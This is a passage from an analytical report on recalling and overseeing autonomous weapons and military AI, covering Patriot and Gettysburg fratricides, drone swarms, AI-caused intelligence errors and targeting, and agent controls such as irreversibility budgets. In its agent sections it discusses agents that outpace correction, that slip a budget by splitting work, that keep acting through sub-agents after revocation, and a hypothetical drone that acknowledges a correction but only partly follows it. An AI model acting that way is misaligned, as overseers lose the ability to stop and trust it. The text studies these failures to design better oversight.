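| Semi-automatic | Ready | The system waits for an operator's approval |
| Automatic | Standby | Nothing fires |
| Automatic | Ready | A launcher fires unless an operator halts the engagement |

Then interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who was coordinating several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. According to Hawley, the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

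There was no ballistic missile. When the interceptor got close to where one should have been, it switched on its own seeker, detected a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

Standby prevented launches while it lasted, but the director could move from the second row of the table to the third with one order, and that order sounded like preparation. Nobody had to name a track or say they wanted to attack it. If the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode, the same order would have led to the first row, and the system would have waited.

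The Army later replaced the standby practice with a control called Weapon Safe. Hawley explains in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that Weapon Safe also prevents automatic launches but requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. This is a better control because the action that releases the missile now has the meaning the operator intends. It might not have saved the Tornado, because the operators who shot it down believed they were under attack.

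After the launch, the director could still have saved the F-18 by aborting the missile in flight. An Army board of inquiry concluded that there had been enough evidence to do so, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered this unfair and an obvious case of hindsight bias. He has never believed the launch crew knew for certain that it had engaged an F-18, and he points out that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

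Hawley's view is more convincing given what the director would have had to work out in the time available. The launcher had fired on an order that the director did not consider an order to fire, and the track it fired at was false. The abort command could help only if the director had realised at least that the track was false. A working stop control can therefore be unusable in practice if the information that would justify using it reaches the person in charge too late or not at all.

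US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements in that phase of the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. That figure is a share of engagements, not a friendly aircraft's chance of being hit, since it leaves out all the friendly aircraft that flew past Patriot batteries safely. Eleven engagements are also too few for a reliable error rate.

After a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F-18 in 2003, the Air Force stopped letting Patriot units fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to get permission, so the rule effectively took the Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what damage the rule might have allowed.

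The Army also changed its training and now encourages operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley doubts that this is enough, because people are very bad at watching an automatic system for hours and then intervening correctly in seconds. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In tests of Patriot software upgrades, similar mistakes still happened when events did not follow the script.

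Hawley accepts automatic air defence because an attack by many ballistic missiles at once could overwhelm operators who insisted on checking each one. He considers it a mistake to trust the machine too little, as well as too much. But he concludes that a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automatic one in practice, whatever the controls on its console. In *Controlling armed robots*, Hawley describes the Army as slowly backing away from using the Patriot in fully automatic mode after 25 years of experience.

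### The USS Gettysburg

A more recent case shows that approval by a senior officer doesn't prevent this kind of mistake. In December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from missiles and drones launched by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The Navy published its investigation a year later. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the cruiser fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornets between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time. One missile hit a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet.

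Here the ship's captain decided to shoot, but he had poor information. The cruiser's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship's IFF system was faulty, and the people on watch didn't know. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The jet that the Gettysburg shot down appeared to its crew to be a Houthi anti-ship missile.

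The first signs of trouble came at 11:25, when a military lawyer with the strike group noticed friendly markings on a track that others had identified as a missile, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that for almost five minutes the battle watch captain gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire. The War Zone reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

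An order within the first few seconds might have prevented the second launch, even if it came too late for the first jet. Five minutes was far too long for either. In terms of the recall inequality, noticing and deciding took up almost all the available time, and sending the order would have been quick.

Investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given everything he could have known, and that his team failed to help him regain an accurate understanding of the situation. They also blamed a lack of joint training, since the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was not confined to cruisers. The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and has introduced 15 training initiatives.

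Better IFF software should reduce the number of friendly aircraft misidentified as hostile. It may also lead crews to doubt the display less often, so the Navy will still need people who can recognise when a track is wrongly marked hostile and whom others will listen to when they say so.

### One supervisor, many drones

The Patriot director and the battle watch captain each had a few tracks to handle, but manufacturers want one person to supervise many weapons at once. The Polish company WB Group claims that a single operator can effectively control up to ten of its Warmate loitering munitions in a coordinated attack. STM says it has tested the Kargu-2 with software for swarms of up to 20. These are sales claims, and Bode and Watts note that many of the swarms that companies advertise are actually remote-controlled or follow a pre-programmed plan.

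A large number of drones does not by itself make this necessary. Rozouvan's figures imply a rate of about 110 Hornets a day. If each flew for two hours, about nine would be in the air at any moment, and Ukraine could probably find nine operators. Giving each drone an operator would be harder if crews launched all 110 in one evening, or if jamming left room for only a few video signals.

The supervisor's workload depends on how often the drones need attention:

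time needed per hour = number of drones × matches per drone per hour × time to check each match

Suppose each drone reports 12 possible targets an hour and the supervisor needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking the reports from five drones takes 30 minutes of every hour, and checking those from ten takes the whole hour, leaving no time to rest or to look at a target again. Even with five drones, if reports came at random times, about half would arrive while the supervisor was busy with another.

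Matches may not come at random, since ten drones searching the same valley could all find the same convoy within a few seconds. If the supervisor needs 10 seconds to check each match and the drones allow 15 seconds for a veto, the supervisor can finish only one check in time, and the other nine drones attack without a completed check. If the drones need approval instead, the last one waits 100 seconds for an answer. A loitering munition can usually wait that long by circling, but a missile interceptor can't.

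A single command that halts the whole group would spare the supervisor from deciding ten times, but every drone has to receive it. If each one has the same chance of receiving the order and the failures are independent, the chance that all of them receive it is that chance multiplied by itself once for each drone:

| Chance that a given drone receives the order | All 10 receive it | All 20 receive it |
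|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

If each drone has a 95% chance of receiving the recall order, one drone in a group of 20 will miss it on average. Repeating the order would quickly solve this if the failures were independent, but often they are not. A drone behind a hill or next to a jammer will probably miss the second message for the same reason it missed the first. Drones that relay messages to each other can get the order around a hill, but a jammer that covers the whole group will block the relays too.

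As with a single missile, a supervisor cannot be sure what a missing acknowledgement means. If 19 out of 20 drones confirm the order, the one that does not may have crashed or may be starting its dive.

Calling off one drone can be harder than halting all of them. Suppose the supervisor calls off a drone because a bus has stopped beside its target. If the group's software assigns targets automatically, it may give the target to another drone because it is still on the list. To protect the bus, the supervisor has to remove the target from the whole group's list, and any drone that has lost contact will still have the old one.

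## AI in intelligence and planning cells

An analysis cell is a staff group that turns intelligence into assessments, target proposals and plans for other people to act on. A wrong output is easy to withdraw while it is only text on one person's screen, but this gets harder as others copy it, plan from it and send forces because of it.

### From a query to a strike

In a hypothetical case, an analyst asks a language model what a warehouse near a port contains. The model has access to shipping records and intercepted messages, and it outputs "rocket engines." The warehouse actually contains irrigation pumps.

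At nine in the morning, only the analyst has seen the language model's answer that the warehouse holds rocket engines. At ten, she puts it in an assessment and sends it to other offices. That afternoon, a targeting officer opens a file on the warehouse, enters "rocket engines" as its contents and cites the assessment. The file doesn't mention a language model because the analyst didn't mention one. The next morning, a commander approves an attack, and at noon an aircraft takes off.

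| Stage | Who relies on the answer | What it takes to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The analyst | She deletes it |
| Assessment | Everyone who received it | A correction that reaches all of them |
| Target proposal | The targeting staff | The correction, plus a search for files that cite the assessment |
| Approval | The commander, planners and aircrew | An order cancelling the attack |
| Weapon released | Nobody needs it any more | A recall of the weapon, if it accepts one |

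When an assessment is copied widely, a correction can fail to reach everyone who has it. Suppose the analyst sends the assessment to three colleagues, each of them forwards it to three more people, and each of those nine forwards it to another three, so that 39 people receive it. She then finds the mistake and sends a correction along the same route, but each time someone should pass it on, there is a 10% chance that it doesn't get through. The correction reaches 90% of the first group, 81% of the second and 73% of the third. On average, about nine of the 39 people never receive it, and most of them are in the third group, who may be closest to the attack.

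Copies can also look like confirmation. If a second analyst summarises the assessment in her own words and somebody later asks the language model about the warehouse again, the model may find two documents that mention rocket engines, both based on the same wrong answer.

### The report about a Chinese ship

A false report of this kind nearly led to a military operation in spring 2026, during the US war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, wrote for CNN that the intelligence report had circulated across the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

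Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* retells CNN's account, in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot to examine intelligence based on a ship's manifest. The chatbot had access to both public information and secret signals intelligence, and it misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which its recipients treated as regular intelligence. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air.

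*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (AFP, The Straits Times, 2026) reports that officials took a closer look at the intelligence report shortly before the boarding. They discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The military then called off the operation.

It isn't clear from the reporting who looked again, or why. That matters because a compulsory check would probably catch the next false report too, while one officer's hunch might not. The account also rests on four anonymous sources. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had not commented when AFP published its story, and the Pentagon didn't respond to CNN. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is a judgement about what China would have done. A boarding party would have found no nuclear components, but it might have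 got into a fight before opening any containers.

The officials had advantages that a missile crew lacks. A cargo ship takes hours or days to reach its destination, so they had time to check again. Nobody had yet used force, and the boarding party and aircrews were people who could receive and understand an order to stop.

The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. A chatbot's answer is easy to recognize in a chat window, but once the analyst had put it in the usual format, readers could not easily tell which statements came from an intercepted message and which came from software. A line at the top naming the tool and the claims it had produced would have taken very little effort to add.

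The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* adds that, according to one of CNN's sources, similar "hallucinations" (confident false outputs) had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community. Some intelligence officials told CNN that analysts were under pressure to publish faster, and there is no single set of guidelines for using these tools.

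### Maven in the war with Iran

The ship report began with one analyst and a chatbot, but the Maven Smart System, the Palantir dashboard that worried Horowitz because of automation bias, supported a whole air campaign. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that Maven produced hundreds of strike coordinates and that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which was then in a contract dispute with the Pentagon.

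People used Maven to generate and prioritise targets in the Iran campaign, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* in The New Indian Express. Claude's role is less clear. "Maven used Claude" could mean that Claude summarised documents for a planner or that it suggested where to aim a missile, which are very different tasks.

Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said that AI helped his staff get through vast quantities of information quickly and that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. His statement doesn't establish how long anyone spent on each approval.

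A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. That isn't how long staff had for each target, because many people work on targets at once and staff usually prepare some of them months or years before a war. But the last checks would have had to keep up with that average rate. If each final review took 20 minutes, 1,000 targets would take 333 hours of work, or 14 people working for 24 hours without a break.

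### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the attack killed 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission put the death toll at more than 150 and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime.

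The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images taken over several years showed walls around it, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noted some of these changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express. The database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

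Officials told Bloomberg that an internal Pentagon inquiry had found several causes, including faulty intelligence, old imagery and heavy dependence on AI. They also mentioned cuts in the staff who work on protecting civilians. The order for an overwhelming air assault had left less time to finalise targets. Some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

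The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former officials quoted by Livingstone blamed old data that people had failed to update. The reporting does not establish that AI chose the school.

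These accounts are compatible. The false entry was a human failure, and it could have led to the same attack even if the war had been planned on paper. But people who believe that software is checking for old data have less reason to check for it themselves. If officials have described the inquiry correctly, it blames the staff's reliance on AI, which is a narrower finding than that an AI system selected a school. After the attack, Palantir built tools to recheck the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies, according to a source who spoke to Bloomberg. Such an automatic check was evidently possible, but it might not have caught this entry because the analyst's note was in a separate system.

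Recall was little help here, even though the Tomahawk is one of the easier missiles to call back. If the missiles fired at Minab were Block IV Tomahawks, controllers may have been able to divert them until shortly before impact. But they had no reason to, because the fact that would have stopped the attack had been in the wrong database for about seven years.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's use of AI to find targets in Gaza raised similar questions earlier. Most of the public detail comes from two +972 Magazine articles by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, *A mass assassination factory* (2023) and *Lavender* (2024), which draw on his interviews with intelligence officers. The Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while the Lavender system, according to the officers, marks people.

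The Israeli military has acknowledged Gospel and says the system quickly extracts intelligence and passes a recommendation to an analyst. It says the aim is for the recommendation to match the analyst's own identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that a machine produced 100 targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, whereas the military had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza. Reporters have identified the machine as Gospel.

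Taken at face value, that is a roughly 730-fold increase. Some of it must come from comparing a war with ordinary years, since an army at war assigns more people to finding targets. The numbers also don't show how many of the new targets were worth attacking. A system can produce more targets by finding rocket stores that analysts had missed, or by labeling things as targets for weaker reasons.

Six officers told Abraham that Lavender gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. At its peak, it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said that a check of several hundred names had found the system right about 90% of the time, and that the army then let them use Lavender's lists widely. Some described spending about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

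If 10% of 37,000 marks were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who were not militants. That figure depends on whether the checked names were typical and on who counted as a militant, and it isn't an estimate of how many people the army attacked. The 20-second check is more telling because it would catch women the system had marked by mistake but miss every man it had wrongly marked. At that speed, one person could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

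The Israeli military rejects this description. It says it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and says analysts must examine each target independently.

The dispute is partly about wording, since a database that combines many sources and ranks the people in it could fit both accounts. The factual disagreement is over whether analysts examined the evidence on each person or spent 20 seconds confirming his sex, and practice may well have varied between units and weeks. Records of individual approvals could settle this, but the military has not published them.

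### How people treat advice from a machine

Several experiments have tested how well people notice wrong advice from a machine, though few of them used soldiers.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran one of the largest experiments on automation bias, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants were also influenced by how competent the adviser, human or AI, was said to be.

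That result suggests a short introductory course could make officers more trusting without making them better judges. But the participants were members of the public, and the study compared people who already knew different amounts about AI rather than training them and measuring the change.

An older experiment more closely resembles the reported mistake at Minab, where staff expected software to warn them. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues gave 80 students a simulated flying task that included watching gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that was usually reliable. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. Both groups could see the gauges, which were correct.

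*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments in which more than 500 people in total looked briefly at images, judged whether each showed an enemy or civilians, and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice gave them no valid reason to change their minds. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in most cases, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to roughly 50%. The images disappeared quickly, though, whereas a targeting officer can usually look again.

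Experience helps people resist wrong suggestions from an AI system, but perhaps less than one would hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists were doing their normal work, without the pressure of an enemy or a waiting commander.

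Suppose an air campaign produces 1,000 proposals and 5% of them are wrong. Reviewers who caught errors as often as the most experienced radiologists would approve 27 of the 50 wrong proposals, and reviewers who caught them as often as the least experienced would approve 40. Military error rates could be much higher or lower. But if volume rises tenfold and reviewers catch the same share of errors, the number of wrong approvals also rises tenfold, and reviewers would probably catch a smaller share because they would have less time for each proposal.

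Ignoring good advice is also harmful. An officer who rejects every warning from a machine will eventually reject a correct warning about a hospital. An armed force needs to measure how often its staff disagree with the software when the software is wrong, and it can do this by inserting known errors into exercises.

### Software that can send orders

Unlike the systems described so far, an AI agent can take the next step itself, without waiting for somebody to read its output. It works towards a goal by making *tool calls*, which are requests for other software to take actions such as searching a database, changing an entry or sending a message.

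The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched Agent Network in June 2026. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), the network's agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. This leaves the decision to a person. Letting the agents change records or issue orders would be a separate step, but technically a small one, since it may only require connecting another tool.

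Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. Testers assume, for example, that the system they examined is the one that goes into service. An agent that remembers earlier work changes from week to week, even if nobody updates it. It may also start using new sources or bring in other agents after officials have certified it. Errors can also accumulate, because each step uses the previous step's output. If every step in a chain of 20 is right 98% of the time, and mistakes are independent and never corrected, the whole chain is right only 67% of the time.

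Work also moves faster when agents pass it to other agents, so there is less time between a failure and its consequences. This reduces the right-hand side of the recall inequality, but people need just as long to notice the failure and decide what to do. Richard and colleagues conclude that an operator's presence does not guarantee oversight.

An agent might also accept a correction without fully following it. In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) imagines eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing. An enemy feeds them false data about a valuable target, and the commander tells the drones to disregard it. One drone acknowledges the instruction but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. Controllers can often see whether a missile has turned, but a planning agent's partial response would be much harder to spot. No experiment supports the 40% figure.

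### The irreversibility budget

The same paper proposes a way to stop agents from doing lasting damage through many small steps. Each tool call receives a score from 0, for something that anyone can easily undo, to 1, for something that nobody can undo. Software adds up the scores as the agent works:

total = score of first action + score of second action + … + score of latest action

The commander sets a limit, which Sahoo calls an irreversibility budget. When the total reaches the limit, the agent pauses until a person authorises it to continue. The agent also has to present its planned actions with a forecast of how much of the budget they will use.

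In the following example, the limit is 1.0 and an agent is working on the warehouse near the port. The scores are invented.

| Action | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Search the shipping records | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Save a draft assessment | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Change the warehouse to "military" in a shared database | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Send the assessment to other offices | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Move a surveillance drone to the port | 0.10 | 0.47 |
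| Reserve an aircraft | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Take the warehouse off a list of protected sites | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Send a target proposal to the strike staff | 0.30 | 1.17 |

No single action here looks alarming, and an officer asked to approve each one might have agreed to all of them. The budget triggers human review based on the actions' combined effect. It also interrupts the reviewer once instead of eight times, which matters because people tend to review requests less carefully when they have to approve them constantly.

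Under the formula, the agent pauses once the total, including the latest action, reaches the limit. If software calculates the total only after each action, the strike staff already have the proposal when the agent stops. It would be safer to add the next action's score in advance, so that the agent pauses at 0.87, before it sends the proposal. The forecast that agents must present would make this possible.

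Whether it makes sense to add the scores depends on what they mean. One possibility is to treat each score as the chance that an action turns out to be impossible to undo. The total is then the expected number of such actions, here 1.17. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one action cannot be undone is

1 − (0.98 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.70) = 73%

The sum is never lower than this probability, so on this reading it is a cautious estimate, though it gives the loss of a draft the same weight as the loss of a life.

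If the scores measure how serious an action is, adding them implies that enough small actions are as serious as one large one. Fifty saved drafts at 0.02 each would use up the whole budget of 1.0, as much as firing a missile, and few commanders would consider the two equally serious.

A generous limit creates the opposite problem, because an agent can take several irreversible actions without a pause. In Sahoo's river scenario, each drone has a limit of 5.0. An agent with that limit could take four completely irreversible actions and reach a total of only 4.0. The budget therefore needs a separate rule that any single action above a certain score, perhaps 0.5, requires approval.

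Actions also affect each other, so the sum of their scores can be too low. Deleting a record might deserve a score of 0.1 while a backup exists, and so might deleting the backup while the record exists. An agent that does both has permanently destroyed the information but used only 0.2 of its budget. The sum can also be too high. An agent that moves a drone to the port and back uses budget for both moves, although everything is where it started.

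Changes over time are harder to score. The agent's message to other offices scored 0.20 when it was sent, because a quick correction would have reached most readers. By the next day, planners had planned an attack based on it, but its score in the table was still 0.20. Software could raise the scores of old actions as people come to rely on them, but it would need a record of who had read the message and what they had done with it.

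Agents might avoid the limit by splitting up the work, so Sahoo adds a budget for the whole group. The eight drones' individual limits add up to 40.0, but their shared limit is 25.0, which they would reach if each used 3.125. This works if the shared total counts every agent that takes part, including any that another agent creates partway through.

With advance checks and a cap on single actions, the sum of the scores is a reasonable alarm for agents that take many minor actions, but a poor measure of harm. How well the alarm works also depends on who sets the scores and on the officer who receives the request for fresh approval. If that officer approves everything, the agent carries on with a new budget.

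### Revoking an agent that has delegated work

Suppose an officer notices the mistake about the warehouse and revokes the agent's authority to use any of its tools. By then, the agent has assigned a second agent to keep a drone over the port and a third to update target files, and has ordered a supply unit to load bombs. Whether those tasks stop depends on how engineers built the system. In ordinary computing, such tasks often continue.

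On Linux and similar operating systems, stopping a program does not automatically stop the programs it started, which keep running under a new parent. Databases usually have more safeguards for permissions. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, blocks an administrator from removing a permission that a user has passed on to others unless the administrator chooses the "cascade" option, which removes the others' permissions too. Even then, any changes those users have made to the records stay in place.

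Many online services give programs an access token, a digital pass that is valid for a fixed time. A service that checks each token with the issuer can reject one as soon as somebody cancels it, but a service that only reads the expiry time will keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires.

| Delegated task | What happens if the officer revokes only the first agent | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
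| Second agent keeps a drone over the port | It continues if it has its own token | Cancelling that token, then redirecting the drone |
| Third agent updates target files | It may continue, and its earlier changes remain | Cancelling its permission and restoring the old entries |
| Supply unit loads bombs | The soldiers continue, since they have an order | A new order from someone they recognise |

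Short-lived tokens limit how long the second agent can continue after the officer acts. If its token lasts an hour, it might continue for up to an hour. With a five-minute token that only a currently authorised agent can renew, it would stop within five minutes, but it would also stop if jamming cut it off from the computer that issues tokens. Designers face the same choice as with a missile that loses its data link.

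To revoke everything, the officer also needs to know what the agent delegated. A list made during testing won't be enough if agents can bring in other agents later, as Richard and colleagues warn. The system would have to record each delegation as it happens, and the agent that requested it, and refuse any task without such a record. An officer could then stop the whole chain with one command, except for orders that have already reached people.

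Stopping everything at once can itself cause harm. An agent might be moving a hospital's entry from an old list of protected sites to a new one. If an officer halts it after it has deleted the old entry but before it has added the new one, the hospital is on neither list. Database engineers prevent this by grouping changes into a transaction, so that either all or none take effect. That works within one database but is much harder across several systems, and a transaction can't include an order that a soldier has already carried out.

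## Can limits set in advance replace the ability to recall?

Armed forces can guard against a mistaken attack by limiting what a weapon may do or by keeping a way to call it back. Both have costs, so it would be convenient if one could replace the other. The argument that limits can do so has three steps:

1. Recall is valuable because it prevents harm that nobody foresaw at release.
2. Tight scope limits leave little unforeseen harm.
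3. Tightly bounded systems therefore need little recall, and looser ones need more.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) divides control over an autonomous system along similar lines. People need to be able to predict what it will do, so that they use it only where it works, and to correct it when it does something they didn't predict. Anyone who argues that limits set in advance can replace recall is treating prediction as a substitute for correction.

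Its account of why recall matters omits that controllers can also use recall to send a Tomahawk to a better target, but it covers the uses that protect civilians. The other two steps are more doubtful.

### Control before launch

Wood (2026) argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon even if nobody can watch or stop it after launch. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks people need to be in the policy loop.

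Some limits are physical. A weapon that carries one grenade can't bring down a tower block, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. The crew can set others. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, engine noise and ground vibration, and can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its crew could keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it only at night, when farmers are indoors but enemy tanks may still be operating. They could also add a camera, require every sensor to agree before an attack, or load a list of markings that identify what the weapon may not attack.

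Wood also uses the comparison with artillery, and adds anti-tank mines and fire-and-forget missiles. All of these would be morally suspect if control had to last until impact. He expects crews to take more precautions as the time and distance between release and impact grow. He assumes that crews act in good faith, know their weapon's weaknesses and don't use weapons that learn new behaviour in the field.

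Horowitz takes a similar view of future combat drones that would fly alongside piloted fighters. He thinks a commander who authorises them to attack enemy bombers on a particular mission has supplied the human judgment and is accountable for the result. He expects this to work best in "cleaner" surroundings, and thinks an autonomous tank would need much more oversight and a narrower mission.

Wood accepts that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air. If a careful crew's weapon destroys a bulldozer by mistake, he would say the crew controlled the weapon but not the outcome. This is a reasonable account of responsibility, but it doesn't support the claim that tight limits leave little unforeseen harm, because a crew can be fully responsible for an attack that a recall would have prevented.

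### The case for continuing control

The advocacy group Human Rights Watch argues in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that autonomous weapons cannot understand the subtle clues that show what people intend, and would struggle to distinguish civilians from combatants, especially in complex and changing situations such as protests. The group also argues that these weapons' opacity and unpredictability would make it hard to hold operators or developers accountable, and that biased algorithms could disproportionately harm people of colour, women and people with disabilities.

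Tight limits answer some of these objections. A missile that can attack only warships in open water doesn't have to identify targets in a crowd. Limits help much less with weapons that attack people, because a soldier can put down his rifle and surrender in a few seconds, while still inside the permitted area and period.

Wood quotes a 2016 text in which Human Rights Watch demands control over "individual attacks, not simply overall operations". He calls this kind of demand a ban in disguise because it would rule out systems that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person can approve each shot. That objection is fair against a rule for all weapons, but a narrower rule could exempt missile defences and still require a person to choose each human target.

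Requiring human control over individual attacks is also different from requiring the ability to recall them. Someone who picks out one ship and fires a homing missile at it has controlled an individual attack, even if nobody can stop the missile. A person watching a drone choose its own targets may lack that control, despite being ready to press a stop button.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven come closer to requiring recall. As Wood presents their view, a system under meaningful human control must respond to the moral reasons that apply in its circumstances, and autonomous weapons are not flexible enough to do so. Wood replies with the example of an office thermostat whose owner sets it in the morning, forgetting that a colleague with a medical condition is coming and will find the room too cold. Wood argues that the owner still controls the thermostat but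 has neglected a duty.

The reply works for a visit that the owner forgot. But recall is for cases like an unannounced visit from the colleague, where the owner hasn't neglected anything, yet the room is still too cold and only someone who can reach the thermostat can help.

CNA (2018), a paper from an American research organisation, argues that human control of autonomous weapons works best when it covers the entire targeting process. On that view, limits and recall are both useful, and neither has to provide all the control.

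### Civilians who arrive after release

How often the scene changes after release depends largely on how long the weapon takes to strike. If civilians arrive at random and at a steady average rate, the chance that at least one group arrives in time to be hit is

1 − e^(−arrivals per hour × hours until impact)

where e is about 2.718. Suppose civilians come to stay beside a radar once every five hours on average, which is 0.2 arrivals per hour. The table uses flight times that Scharre gives for the HARM, an American missile that homes in on radars, and the Harpy. The manufacturer's figure for the Harpy is much higher than his, so the table includes both.

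| Time from release to impact | Chance that civilians arrive |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.06% |
| 4.5 minutes (HARM) | 1.5% |
| 2.5 hours (Harpy, according to Scharre) | 39% |
| 9 hours (Harpy, according to its manufacturer) | 83% |

The claim that tight limits leave little unforeseen harm is about right for an attack that lasts a few seconds. Recall would be of little use there anyway, because nobody could notice a problem, decide what to do and send an order in ten seconds. But the claim is wrong for a weapon that searches for hours, unless somebody has made sure that civilians stay out of the search area.

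Surroundings matter as much as flight time. Beside a busy road, where civilians might arrive every ten minutes, the chance that one arrives during the HARM's short flight rises from 1.5% to 36%. Wood's advice to attack at night would lower the arrival rate, so it could protect civilians as much as a shorter flight would.

### Mistakes inside the limits

A narrow limit can still be wrong. The attack on the school in Minab had a precisely chosen target, and limiting the attack to a smaller area or a shorter flight would not have changed the result.

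The night rule for Wood's anti-tank weapon could fail in a different way. After an air raid, a civilian crew might use a bulldozer to clear rubble at two in the morning, and the weapon could attack it without breaking any of its limits. Recall might help here, unlike at Minab, if somebody was watching the street and could recognise the bulldozer.

Requiring the software to be more confident before it attacks is not a complete solution. Scharre describes a 2015 study of neural networks, the kind of software behind much image recognition. The networks labelled images that look to people like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. Image recognition has improved since then, but high confidence still doesn't guarantee that the software has recognised what a person would see.

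An attack can be a mistake even when the software identifies the target correctly. Scharre considers a drone that patrols during a crisis, before any war has begun, and can attack enemy radars without approval. A radar switches on inside the permitted area and the drone destroys it. The radar may be the kind of object the commander listed, but the commander sent the drone as a precaution and didn't intend to start a war. A rule that the drone may fire only in self-defence would reduce this danger. Without such a rule, much depends on whether someone can call the drone back when the political situation changes.

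### One fault in a hundred weapons

The argument also overlooks the number of weapons in use. Scharre measures risk partly by "damage potential", the damage that a failing system can do before a person can correct it. Apart from the size of the warhead, it depends mainly on how fast the system attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long people take to intervene. For weapons that keep attacking, a rough formula is:

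wrong attacks before correction = number of weapons × wrong attacks per weapon per hour × hours until someone stops them

The number of wrong targets hit stops growing when the weapons run out of ammunition. A Harpy can hit at most one. A reusable drone with six missiles could hit six, but if it needed approval for each launch, its controller could stop after the first mistake.

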